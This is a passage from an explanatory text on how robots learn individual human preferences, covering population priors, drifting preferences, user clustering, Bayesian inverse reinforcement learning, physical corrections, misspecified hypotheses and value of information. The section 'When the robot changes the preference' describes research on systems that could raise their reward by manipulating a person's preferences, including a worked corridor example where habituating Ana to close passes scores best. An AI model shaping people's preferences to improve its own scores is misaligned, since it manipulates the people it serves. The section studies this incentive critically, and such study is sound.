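| Passes observed | Uncertainty with the prior | Uncertainty without it |
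|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 seconds | 1.00 seconds |
| 12 | 0.50 seconds | 0.58 seconds |
| 96 | 0.20 seconds | 0.20 seconds |

The prior helps most in the first few meetings and hardly matters after a hundred. It reduces the average error across the population by pulling every estimate toward the mean, which tends to make estimates for unusual people less accurate. After 4 passes, the robot would typically be more accurate without the prior for anyone whose limit is more than about 1.7 seconds from the mean. About 8% of people are in this group, and the robot can't identify them in advance.

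The prior also has to come from people similar to those the robot will meet. If a robot learns it from hospital staff hurrying between wards, its first guesses about visitors on crutches will probably be too low.

### Preferences that drift

So far, Ana's limit has stayed the same while the robot watched. Suppose instead that it drifts, changing between one meeting and the next by a random amount with a standard deviation d of 0.1 seconds. Old readings then gradually go out of date. If v is the square of the robot's uncertainty after one pass, drift adds d² to it before the next, and the new reading brings it down again:

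new v = (v + d²)σ² / (v + d² + σ²)

Eventually each reading removes only as much uncertainty as the drift has added. This happens when

v = (√(d⁴ + 4d²σ²) − d²) / 2

For a drift of 0.1 seconds and an error of 2 seconds, v is 0.195, so the uncertainty never falls below about 0.44 seconds, however long the robot watches. The uncertainty is 0.54 seconds after 12 passes and has almost reached the minimum by 50. After that, each new reading gets about 5% of the weight in the estimate, and the last 14 passes together get half. Better readings would help more than a longer record. Halving the error of each reading to 1 second would lower the minimum to about 0.31 seconds.

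A robot that ignores the drift does worse because it gives the oldest readings as much weight as the newest, and it can't detect the problem from its own calculations. After 96 passes, it will put its uncertainty at 0.2 seconds, but its typical error will be about 0.6 seconds.

### Grouping similar people

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between one model for everyone and one per person. Its method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy for each group.

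Researchers give two reasons for not training a separate model for each person. Each user provides few labels, some of them wrong, so a model trained on one user's labels is unstable. Manufacturers may also have to check every policy before they release it. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be a heavy burden if every wearer had a different policy. A single shared policy is easier to check but tends to neglect people with minority preferences.

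PREC works in four steps:

1. Each user labels short stretches of robot movement as good or bad.
2. A neural network learns from everyone's recordings to predict how the robot's state will change. It doesn't use the labels at this stage, so wrong labels can't distort what it learns.
3. The method assigns each user to the group whose reward function best explains their labels, then retrains each group's reward function, and repeats. Labels from outside a group also count, at 5% of the normal weight, so that a group with few members doesn't fit itself too closely to them.
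4. It trains one policy for each group's reward function.

The tests used 30 simulated users and four simulated walking robots. The users gave different weights to three features, such as stability and energy use, and each supplied 50 or 100 labels. With three or five groups, PREC satisfied users better than a single shared policy or separate policies did, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%. This largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. In another test with one of the robots, grouping was clearly better with 10 to 50 labels per user, but separate policies gave the highest average satisfaction with 500.

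The corridor example shows why more data can reverse the result. Suppose the building contains two equal groups, with limits of 2 and 4 seconds, which also gives a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The robot only has to work out which group Ana belongs to. With the same readings as before, it will be right 84% of the time after 4 passes and 96% after 12. But if Ana's limit is actually 3, a robot that uses the groups will always be off by a second, while a model of Ana alone will keep improving.

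The separate policies in PREC's tests shared nothing between users, so they lacked even a population prior. Kim and colleagues also compared PREC with two methods that describe each user with a few learned numbers and share the rest of the model. PREC generally beat these too, but both came from language research and the team had to adapt them.

Testers have to check a robot's policies however much data there is, but this is easier when only a few numbers differ between people. The robot can then have one policy that takes c as an input, and testers can check it across the plausible range of c. The navigation system by Sethuraman and colleagues takes its weights as inputs in this way.

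People in different groups may share the same values and differ only in how much weight they give each one. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this idea. The method learns one definition of each value, such as safety, for the whole society and a separate set of weights for each group. In one test, 28 simulated agents with 14 different sets of weights compared car journeys on safety, comfort and whether the car reached the destination. The method sorted the agents into four to six groups and reproduced about 91% of their overall preferences.

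This approach requires people to use nearly the same definitions. If Ana counts anything under a metre as a close pass and Ben counts only passes under half a metre, the robot can't compare the weights it learns for them. Even one person's weights can be hard to separate. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note that correlations between values made learning harder in a simulated route-choice problem. If the fastest route is usually the most comfortable too, a person who takes it might care about speed or comfort.

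### Different places and different tasks

A robot can learn even less from a few observations if Ana's preferences depend on where she is. Sethuraman and colleagues' system distinguishes four standard room types, three levels of light and whether people are present, which makes 24 combinations before it considers any objects. A dozen passes would leave at least half of these combinations unobserved.

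Suppose the robot distinguishes only four places and sees Ana three times in each. If it starts again from the population prior in every place, its uncertainty about her limit there is 0.76 seconds, compared with 0.5 if all 12 passes counted toward one limit. If her limits in different places are similar, the robot can do better by using her average limit elsewhere as its starting guess for a new place, just as it used the population mean as its starting guess for a new person.

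A single spoken request can cover many situations. Sethuraman and colleagues' system stores what a user says as a written rule, along with the conditions in which it applies. If Ana asks the robot to keep further away in dim light, the rule can cover every dim room, including rooms where the robot has never seen her. She can also read the rule and correct it.

Preferences may also differ from task to task. *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, which the publisher ELSP put out in 2026, describes a study in which people showed a robot arm how to do a household task, such as putting dishes in a dishwasher. The arm then adjusted its motion over several interactions to estimate their preferences. When they moved to another task, such as closing the dishwasher, the arm tried to reuse the estimate.

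In the study, Brendan Hertel and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Lowell found that preferences differed between people. They also differed between tasks, particularly in how smooth people wanted the motion to be. People wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they did, so, as in the studies of automated cars, simply copying them wouldn't have given them what they wanted. The tasks were short and the study used only a robot arm, but the results suggest that what a robot learned about Ana in the corridor may not apply when it hands her a cup.

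### First guesses from a language model

Before the robot has seen Ana, designers could ask a language model what someone like her probably wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that language models may have learned roughly what people mean by words such as "helpful", but would be poor models of people on their own. They suggest building this knowledge of meanings into a more structured model of how people decide.

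Tests of whether language models can represent particular groups of people have had mixed results. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes two. Ariba Khan and colleagues (2025) examined surveys that measure how closely language models match the values of different cultures. They found that results depended on the survey's design, that a match on some issues didn't predict a match on others, and that prompts couldn't reliably make a model take a particular culture's view. Rozen and colleagues (2024) found that models expressed values in the coherent patterns psychologists find in people only when the prompt described a person.

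Both tests predate today's models, which may do better, and neither involved corridors. But a model's answer can be coherent and still be inaccurate. Given the description "a 68-year-old nurse", a model may describe a believable person who has little in common with the actual nurse in the corridor.

The harm from a stereotype depends largely on how confident the robot is in it. Suppose the robot uses a language model to guess Ana's limit from her age, 68. The guess is 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but her real limit is 3 seconds. By the formula above, this guess counts for as much as 16 passes, so after 12 passes with an average reading of 3, the robot's estimate is still 4.1. If designers give the guess a standard deviation of 2 seconds, it counts for only one pass and the estimate is 3.2. Designers can work out how much confidence to place in such guesses by comparing them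 with the observed limits of people the robot has already seen many times. They should also check each group separately, because the guesses may be wrong in the same way for everyone who fits a stereotype.

Even a true generalisation about a group may be of little use for learning about one person. Suppose half the people in the building are over 60 and their average limit is 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.5 for everyone else, while the standard deviation across the whole building is still 1 second. Despite this large difference between groups, knowing Ana's age reduces the robot's initial uncertainty about her limit only from 1 second to 0.87. The robot would learn as much by watching her pass someone once or twice.

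### Whether there is a fixed preference to find

All of these methods assume that Ana has a limit for the robot to find, even if it drifts or varies from place to place. Much research in psychology and economics casts doubt on this. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In their best-known experiments, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the second bet.

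*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews this research and related findings. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Making a choice can also change what a person prefers, most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

Ana might therefore act as though her limit were 3 seconds, but say "6 seconds" when a researcher asks how long she would wait to avoid a close pass. The robot could average the two to 4.5 seconds if both were noisy measurements of one true limit. But if she formed each limit only when the choice or question came up, 4.5 seconds may not describe her in any situation.

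Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem on irrational people discussed earlier, has argued that people have *partial preferences*, which are clear in familiar situations but undefined in some others. Ana knows how she feels about a colleague brushing past her, but she may have no opinion about a silent robot overtaking her from behind until it happens. On this view, someone has to construct her full reward function from her partial preferences, and there may be several reasonable ways to do it. A robot that assumes she already knows her full reward function may treat her first answer as final, when it should find out what she thinks about less familiar cases.

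Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, so a robot needs to understand those to predict how a preference extends to new situations. If Ana goes wide around people only because she worries about making them spill their coffee, the robot can't infer from a limit of 3.4 seconds that she may not mind passing closely when nobody has a cup.

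They also point out that a person can lack a preference between two options without finding them equally good. If Ana thought a close pass and a 3-second detour were equally good, she would prefer the detour once it was shortened to 2.5 seconds. If she has no settled view on how to weigh time against space, she may still be undecided after the change. Designers can represent this with an interval. For example, Ana prefers the detour if it takes less than 2 seconds, prefers the close pass if the detour takes more than 4, and has no preference in between.

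Such gaps have experimental support. Li cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. In the corridor, a gap may look the same as the random errors of the Boltzmann rule, since both can lead Ana to go wide on some days and not on others. A robot that assumes random errors will become more and more certain of a precise limit that doesn't exist.

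### When the robot changes the preference

The drift calculation treated changes in Ana's limit as random, but the robot may cause some of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems whose actions can change a person's reward function. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, but it makes him want to see them. If the system tries to maximise his total satisfaction, added up moment by moment over a long enough period, it will change his preferences in this way.

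Something similar could happen in the corridor. Suppose a wide pass always takes 4 seconds and Ana's limit is 6 seconds, so she wants the robot to go wide. Suppose also that 20 close passes would get her so used to the robot that her limit would fall to 1 second. Over 100 meetings, the total scores depend on which limit the designers use.

| Limit used to score each pass | Robot always goes wide | Robot always passes closely |
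|---|---|---|
| Her original limit, 6 | −400 | −600 |
| Her limit at the time | −400 | −200 |
| The limit she would end up with, 1 | −400 | −100 |

If the designers use her limit at the time, the robot does best by passing closely from the first day. It loses 120 points on the 20 passes she dislikes, but because of them it loses only 1 point on each of the other 80. If the robot plans no more than 33 meetings ahead, it does better by going wide. Carroll and colleagues find that shorter planning can reduce a system's incentive to influence people, but isn't a complete solution and can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

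Using Ana's original limit removes the incentive in this example, but it can also lock in a preference she would be glad to lose. Perhaps her limit is 6 only because robots make her nervous, and she would like to get over that. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical problem can describe either manipulation or welcome help, depending on what the numbers represent. They compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences change. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that it left the system unable to act in many situations.

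A system's influence on people can also affect the data used to learn their preferences. The Google Maps trips came from people who were using the app for navigation at the time, so some of their apparent preferences may reflect routes the app had suggested. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should measure and control a system's effect on people's preferences, and limit manipulation.

### Why stable preferences over narrow matters may be enough

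Defenders of preference learning can accept much of this criticism and still argue that it matters little for many robots. A robot in a corridor only has to choose the better way to pass Ana, and she may have a stable view on that even if she has none on larger questions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that reward functions can work well in narrow settings without serious dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. They object to using them for a general assistant that helps someone over a long period in many parts of life. For such a system, they recommend standards for what a good assistant should do. Carroll and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to weigh someone's past wishes against their present ones.

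The Google Maps results partly support the defenders. The researchers split two weeks of trips by date, so the system had to predict trips on days it had not learned from. It still did considerably better than the hand-tuned method. Drivers' preferences, taken together, were therefore stable enough over that period for the system to improve recommendations, although individual drivers may have changed their minds.

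An unstable preference matters only when it affects what the robot should do. Suppose Ana's detour limit is 3 seconds judging by her behaviour and 6 seconds by her own account. Either way, the robot should go wide when that takes 2 seconds and pass closely when going wide would take 8. It has to decide which answer to trust only when the detour would take between 3 and 6 seconds.

This argument is weaker against the problem of influence. Passing distance is about as narrow a preference as a robot could learn, yet the robot in the example above still had an incentive to change what Ana wanted, because it met her every day and its designers rewarded it for later passes that she minded less.

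## Keeping several hypotheses about a person and updating them

The formula in the last section treated each pass as a reading of Ana's limit in seconds, but the robot only sees whether she goes wide or passes closely. It can still learn from this by listing several possible limits and checking how well each predicts what she does. The result is a *posterior*, the probabilities the robot gives to the possible preferences after accounting for the evidence.

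Ramachandran and Amir (2007) brought this method to IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They give a probability to each of the many reward functions that fit a person's behaviour, instead of picking one.

### One update, worked through

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the hypotheses.
2. Give each one a prior probability, for example from what the robot knows about other people.
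3. Choose a *likelihood*, a rule for how probable each observation would be if a given hypothesis were true. Here it is the Boltzmann choice rule.
4. After an observation, multiply each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Keep all the results and use them as the prior for the next observation.

Step 4 is Bayes' rule:

P(c | choice) = P(choice | c) × P(c) / P(choice)

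Here P(choice) is the sum of P(choice | c) × P(c) over every c on the list.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to Ana's limit being 1, 3 or 5 seconds. A wide pass takes 2 extra seconds, and β is 1. The robot sees her make a wide pass at one meeting and a close pass at the next.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of a wide pass | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
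| Posterior after the wide pass | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Chance of a close pass | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Posterior after the close pass | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The first 0.14 is 0.27 divided by the sum of 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95, since the equal priors cancel out. The robot would end up with the same probabilities if the close pass had come first. Limits of 1 and 3 seconds end up equally probable because the 2-second detour lies halfway between them, so seeing one wide pass and one close pass is as likely under one limit as under the other.

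After the wide pass, the most probable limit is 5 seconds, although the robot gives it a probability slightly below one half. One pass later, 5 is the least probable of the three. A robot that had stored only its best guess would have had no record of how probable the other two were. The average over the posterior moves less abruptly than the best guess, from 3.7 seconds to 2.3. Ramachandran and Amir point out that the average minimises the expected squared error, and that the single most probable reward function can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks.

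They also proved that Ng and Russell's method from 2000 is a special case of their own. When the expert is perfectly rational and the robot knows the expert's whole policy, the 2000 method returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero. A method that gives only one answer can therefore depend on an unstated prior.

### Sampling when there are many weights

Listing every hypothesis soon becomes impractical. Eight weights with ten possible values each give 100 million combinations, and the robot may have to work out the best behaviour for every one.

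Ramachandran and Amir therefore visit only some of the combinations, using a method called *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. The robot starts with any reward function and picks a similar one at random. It switches to the new one if that one is more probable given the evidence, and otherwise switches with a chance equal to the new one's probability divided by the current one's. In the long run, the share of time it spends at each reward function equals that function's posterior probability.

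For Ana's three limits after both passes, the robot accepts a proposed move from 3 to 5 about 22% of the time, because the probability of 5 (0.10) is about 22% of the probability of 3 (0.45). It always accepts a move from 5 to 3. The robot needs only these ratios, so it never has to sum over all the hypotheses, which is the hardest part of Bayes' rule when the list is long.

Each step still requires the best policy for the new reward function. Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk keeps the policy from the previous step and updates it only when it is no longer the best, which usually takes little computation. They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, where it learned from simulated agents that behaved well but imperfectly. Its estimated rewards were substantially closer to the true ones than those of Ng and Russell's method, and its learned policies performed closer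 to the best possible.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why random steps can be inefficient. The robot rejects most large steps, while small steps make each sample almost a copy of the last. The paper's method uses the slope of the posterior to find reward functions that are far apart but still probable. A robot that stops sampling too early may have explored only one peak of the posterior, and it will then seem more certain than the evidence justifies.

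### Counting the same evidence more than once

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the observations are independent once the preference is known. Ramachandran and Amir justify this independence assumption by assuming that the expert's policy doesn't change over time or depend on earlier events.

Suppose the tracking software cuts one of Ana's wide passes into five clips and records each as a separate choice. If the robot starts from equal probabilities, a single wide pass should lower the probability of a limit of 1 to 14%. Instead, the robot multiplies by the same likelihood five times and ends up with 0.1% for a limit of 1, 21% for 3 and 79% for 5. It has nearly ruled out a limit of 1, even though someone with that limit goes wide in 27% of such meetings. The robot would then have to observe five close passes, instead of one, to make a limit of 1 as probable as a limit of 3.

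In practice the dependence is often harder to spot. If Ana has a sore shoulder one morning and keeps extra distance from everybody, the robot learns less from five passes that morning than from five passes on different days. One crude correction is to raise each likelihood to a power below 1, so that five related passes count as, say, two.

A β that is too high also makes the robot overconfident. Suppose Ana's limit is 5, but she absent-mindedly passes someone closely when a wide pass would have taken 2 seconds. Starting from equal probabilities, a robot that assumes a β of 1 still gives the true limit a 4.5% chance. If it assumes a β of 3, the chance falls to about 0.01%.

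Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated grid worlds. Overestimating people's reliability did much more harm than underestimating it, so they recommend erring on the low side. They estimated β by having the simulated people pursue known reward functions, much as the robot could time Ana's routes around a pillar. With people who made random errors, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. It also helped with short-sighted people, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen.

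### What different kinds of evidence add

The robot can learn from more than how Ana walks. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a robot can interpret many kinds of behaviour as choices that follow the Boltzmann rule. Its designers have to specify which options the person had and what each option meant for the robot's behaviour. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that they preferred it doing nothing to what it was about to do.

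| Evidence | Options the person is assumed to have had | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path they could have taken | exp(β × reward of the path), divided by the sum of the same expression over all paths |
| Physical correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The same form, using the reward of the corrected path minus a penalty for effort |
| Comparison | The two options shown | exp(β × reward of the preferred option), divided by the sum for both options |
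| State of a room | Every way they could have acted earlier | The total probability of all the pasts that lead to this state |
| Action during shared work | Everything they could have done at that moment | exp(β × reward of the action), divided by the sum for all the available actions |

A demonstration can reveal several preferences at once. Jeon and colleagues use the example of a person crossing a room with a rug. If the person is asked to compare two routes to the same goal, one across the rug and one around it, the robot learns what they think of the rug but nothing about the goal. If they demonstrate the route around the rug, the robot also learns that they wanted to reach the goal. However, the robot may wrongly assume that the person could have taken certain other routes, for example when they are carrying boxes.

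When a robot asks someone to compare options, it knows what the options are because it showed them. The person only has to pick one, which can be much easier than performing the task. But each answer contains little information, and what the person says may not match how they behave.

Whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative depends on the person's reliability. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations revealed more when simulated people were very reliable, while comparisons revealed more when they were erratic, even if β, the reliability parameter, was the same for both. An erratic person choosing among many paths often picks one that reveals little, whereas a comparison can leave such paths out. In a study with seven people, they deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Fitting β to the participants improved what the robot learned from their demonstrations.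 It made little difference to what the robot learned from comparisons, which people answered almost without error.

Physical corrections are most useful for details. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes a study in which 10 people pushed a robot arm to make it hold a cup upright, move closer to a table or avoid passing over a laptop. When the arm learned from the pushes, it performed better and required less effort and time from people than when it gave way and then returned to its old path. To react quickly enough, it kept only the most probable weights from the posterior.

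One push usually changes several things. If Ana pushes the corridor robot toward the wall, she gets more space, but the robot also slows down and may infer that she wanted that too. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a bag of groceries. A person pushes one arm away from an obstacle, which brings it closer to the other arm and squeezes the bag. A robot that treats this push as independent of the next one infers that the person wants the bag squeezed. Li and colleagues instead compute one likelihood for the whole sequence, based on the paths that the pushes produce and the effort they take. In experiments with people, this worked better than treating the pushes separately or looking only at the final path.

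The state in which people leave a room is evidence of their preferences, even if the robot never saw them there. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the example of an unbroken vase in the middle of a room. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have had a 90% chance of breaking it by now, and someone who did care would have had a 5% chance. An intact vase is then 9.5 times as likely if the person cares about it as if they don't. In their simulations, the robot learned to walk around the vase although its instructions mentioned only a door. It also learned to pick apples after seeing some in a basket.

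A robot that inferred people's preferences from the state of a room broke a vase that stood far from anyone's usual route. People would have left the vase intact whether or not they cared about it, so finding it intact gave the robot almost no evidence of what they wanted. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, note a similar problem with effort: a robot won't infer a wish for cleanliness from a messy room, although the owner may want it clean and not have made the effort. In a shared corridor, the robot also has to work out whose preferences it is seeing. Chairs pushed against the wall suggest that somebody wanted room to pass, but that person may have been the cleaner.

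If the different kinds of evidence are independent given the person's preferences, the robot can multiply their likelihoods, using a separate β for each kind. Suppose that after the two passes in the worked example, Ana tells the robot she would rather wait 2 seconds than have it pass her closely. If the robot assumes a β of 2 because she thought about her answer, the probability of a limit of 3 rises from 45% to 72%, and that of a limit of 1 falls to 10%. With a β of 1, the probabilities would be 60% and 22%.

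Multiplying the likelihoods of two pieces of evidence is wrong if both are reactions to the same event, as when Ana pushes the robot away and then complains that it came too close. The robot can also learn from which kind of feedback she chose. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct or instruct it, which suggests that stopping it was more appropriate.

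### A study of learning during shared work

People who work with a robot are often too busy to teach it. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether the robot could also learn from how people do their own part of the job. They called their method PIE, for preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback.

In their task, a person and a robot make pizzas. The robot fetches ingredients and the person puts them on the pizza. Both know the recipe, but only the person knows how they want it made. People might want the cheese on before the sauce, or at most two ingredients on the shared table at a time. Eight weights describe these preferences, six for the order of ingredients and two for how many are on the table.

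PIE relies on the assumption that the same weights apply to both partners:

R = R_goal + g × w·(φ_R + φ_H)

R_goal rewards progress on the pizza, w is the list of weights, φ_R and φ_H are the features of the robot's and the person's actions, and g is a fixed number that sets how much preferences count. If a person puts the cheese on before the sauce, the robot can learn to fetch the cheese first. This is reasonable for pizza because the person needs the ingredients in that order. Learning from the person's own actions is riskier in a corridor, because Ana may want the robot to keep further away than she does herself. People often wanted automated cars to keep further away than they did themselves.

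The explicit feedback comes from two buttons. If a person approves of what the robot just did, PIE counts that action as better than the alternatives. If they disapprove, PIE counts the alternatives as better, although the feedback doesn't show which one the person wanted. The implicit feedback comes from the person's own actions. PIE treats each action as a choice over everything else the person could have done at that moment.

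PIE multiplies all these likelihoods. It then takes a set of randomly chosen weights and adjusts each member step by step to fit the feedback better. The resulting collection of good fits differs from a posterior as Ramachandran and Amir define it, because the share of the collection near some value doesn't measure how probable that value is.

Candon and colleagues ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each. They measured error as the distance between the true weights and the average estimate. They also measured conflicts, the share of the robot's actions that would differ from the best ones if it acted on that estimate. Then 21 people, 16 of them students, each made three pizzas with a real robot arm.

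| Feedback used | Error in simulation, after ten pizzas | Error with real people, after three pizzas | Conflicts with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| The person's actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

In the simulations, using both kinds of feedback gave a lower error than using either alone. The table shows averages over three levels of β, but when β was 1 or 10, the error with both kinds fell to 0.08 or 0.09. The worst result, 0.44, came from using only the buttons with an assumed β of 0.1. The simulated people pressed a button after every robot action and never made a mistake, so a robot that assumed this β was ignoring nearly perfect information.

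In those runs the robot knew how reliable the person's actions were. In a second set, Candon and colleagues gave it the wrong β for the actions, and the error rose significantly. It rose most when the true β was 1 and the robot assumed 10, which fits Ghosal and colleagues' warning about overestimating β. Giving the robot the wrong β for the buttons mattered less, raising the average error from 0.10 to 0.12.

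With real people, Candon and colleagues estimated each participant's reliability from a practice pizza. A second, talking robot occasionally reminded participants to use the buttons. Using both kinds of feedback again gave the lowest error, but the three methods didn't differ significantly overall (p = 0.07). Using only the buttons gave a significantly higher error than the average of the three, and the team advises caution about the other results.

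The results with real users give some support to the idea that a robot should learn from people's actions as well as from buttons, but hardly any to the idea that buttons help once the robot is learning from actions. Adding the buttons reduced the error from 0.91 to 0.85 but raised conflicts from 33% to 36%, and neither change was larger than about one standard error. The errors were also several times as large as in the simulations, although real participants made only three pizzas.

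Two features of the study made the task easier than everyday work. Participants picked their preference from a list that the experimenter explained, so the robot's eight weights could always describe what they wanted. The researchers also ran the learning afterwards on recordings, so participants never had to respond to a robot whose behaviour changed as it learned.

### What a posterior cannot do

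A hypothesis that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, and it stays at zero whatever likelihood the robot multiplies it by. Suppose Ana's limit is 8, but the robot considers only 1, 3 and 5. When a wide pass takes 6 seconds, she goes wide 88% of the time. A limit of 5 gives a poor forecast of 27%, but a limit of 3 gives a worse one of 5%. If she goes wide in nine of ten such meetings, the robot will favour 5 over 3 by more than 4 million to 1.

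Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, explain that robots that choose among several hypotheses about a person assume one of them is right. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down because they want cups kept close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses involves distance from the table. The robot will attribute the push to something else that changed at the same time. It needs a separate check to detect that none of its hypotheses is right.

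Designers can make the list of hypotheses longer, and for a single number like c, they can cover every delay from zero to a minute. A missing feature, such as whether the other person is carrying coffee, is harder to allow for. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) avoid a fixed list of features by training neural networks to give what the person did a higher score than similar alternatives.

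Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, found features by recording which options 25 people tried and which they ignored while customising a robot's sounds, videos and head movements. With 42 other people, these features worked better for learning preferences than features a program had found without human input. Bobu and colleagues caution that even a complex model may not cover everything people want and can fit the latest observations too closely.

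If two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, their likelihoods are equal, so observing that behaviour doesn't change their relative probabilities from those in the prior. The space and courtesy accounts predict the same behaviour when Ana meets people who won't yield. If the designers initially consider the space account twice as likely as the courtesy account, the robot will keep giving it a probability of 67%, however many such meetings it sees. That figure comes entirely from the designers, though it could be mistaken for something the robot learned from Ana. They can check for this by repeating the calculation with a different prior and seeing whether the answer changes.

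## Acting and asking questions while unsure

After seeing Ana make one wide pass and one close pass, the robot gave probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 to limits of 1, 3 and 5 seconds. Suppose it now meets her where a wide pass would delay her by 2 seconds. A close pass is as bad for her as a delay equal to her limit, which averages 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 2.3 seconds. The robot goes wide because 2 seconds is less than this average, even though there is a 45% chance that she would have preferred the close pass.

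### What an answer is worth

Suppose the robot could first ask Ana for her limit and get a perfectly accurate answer. It would pass closely if her limit was 1, for a penalty of 1 point, and otherwise go wide, for a penalty of 2. The average penalty is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.55, so the answer saves her 0.45 seconds, which is called the *value of information*. Ana needs longer than that to answer, so asking isn't worthwhile for a single pass. Over fifty passes at this spot, the answer would save her about 22 seconds, and a question that takes her 5 seconds would have saved her more time than it took by the twelfth pass.

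A less reliable answer is less useful. Suppose Ana says whether she would rather wait 2 seconds than have a close pass. If her answers follow the Boltzmann rule with a β of 2, the saving is 0.34 seconds per pass. With a β of 1, which makes her answers less reliable, the saving is 0.19 seconds.

The figure of 22 seconds also assumes that the robot would learn nothing else before then. If it will soon see Ana choose for herself a few more times, it can learn much of what it needs without interrupting her. It may learn very little from its own wide passes, because it never sees how she reacts to a close one. If her limit is 1 second, the robot could keep passing wide for years and make her wait each time. It could try one close pass and watch her reaction, which on average would be only 0.3 seconds worse for her than a wide pass. But if her limit is 5 seconds, the close pass would be 3 seconds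 worse for her, and nobody has asked her whether she wants to take part in the experiment.

Information has value only if it could change what the robot does. At this spot, finding out whether Ana's limit is 3 or 5 has no value, because the robot should go wide in both cases. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth (2025) explains in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the proof assumes that learning doesn't change the options, and that the decision-maker is certain to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the option with the best average outcome.

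### Average outcomes, worst cases and norms

So far, the robot has chosen the action with the best average outcome. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that this choice is optimal if the robot will receive no more evidence.

A more cautious robot could guard against the worst plausible preference. A close pass loses Ana 5 points if her limit is 5, so this robot goes wide whenever the detour is shorter than 5 seconds. The designers could instead have the robot follow a social norm, such as a rule that robots in the building always pass people widely.

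| Delay from a wide pass | Best average outcome | Worst plausible preference | Norm of passing widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Wide | Wide | Wide |
| 4 seconds | Close | Wide | Wide |
| 6 seconds | Close | Close | Wide |

Choosing by the average suits small, frequent losses, since the robot's mistakes with Ana delay her by only a second or two and its good guesses make up for them. Guarding against the worst case suits harm that later passes can't make up for, such as knocking down someone on crutches. It can be wasteful for ordinary delays. With a 4-second detour, it protects Ana from losing 1 point if her limit is 5 but makes her lose 3 points if her limit is 1. It also depends heavily on which preferences the designers count as plausible. If they include a limit of 60 seconds, however improbable, the robot will make everyone wait for up to a minute.

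A robot that looks only at the worst case may also have no reason to ask questions. At the 2-second detour, the worst outcome is a 2-second wait whether or not Ana tells it her limit, so this rule gives no value to even a perfect answer.

A norm works well with strangers, about whom the robot knows almost nothing, and in crowded places where people need to predict what the robot will do. But it ignores evidence about the individual. At the 6-second detour, following the norm makes Ana wait even though a close pass would be better under all three limits. To reduce this problem, designers can have the robot start with the norm and depart from it for people it knows well.

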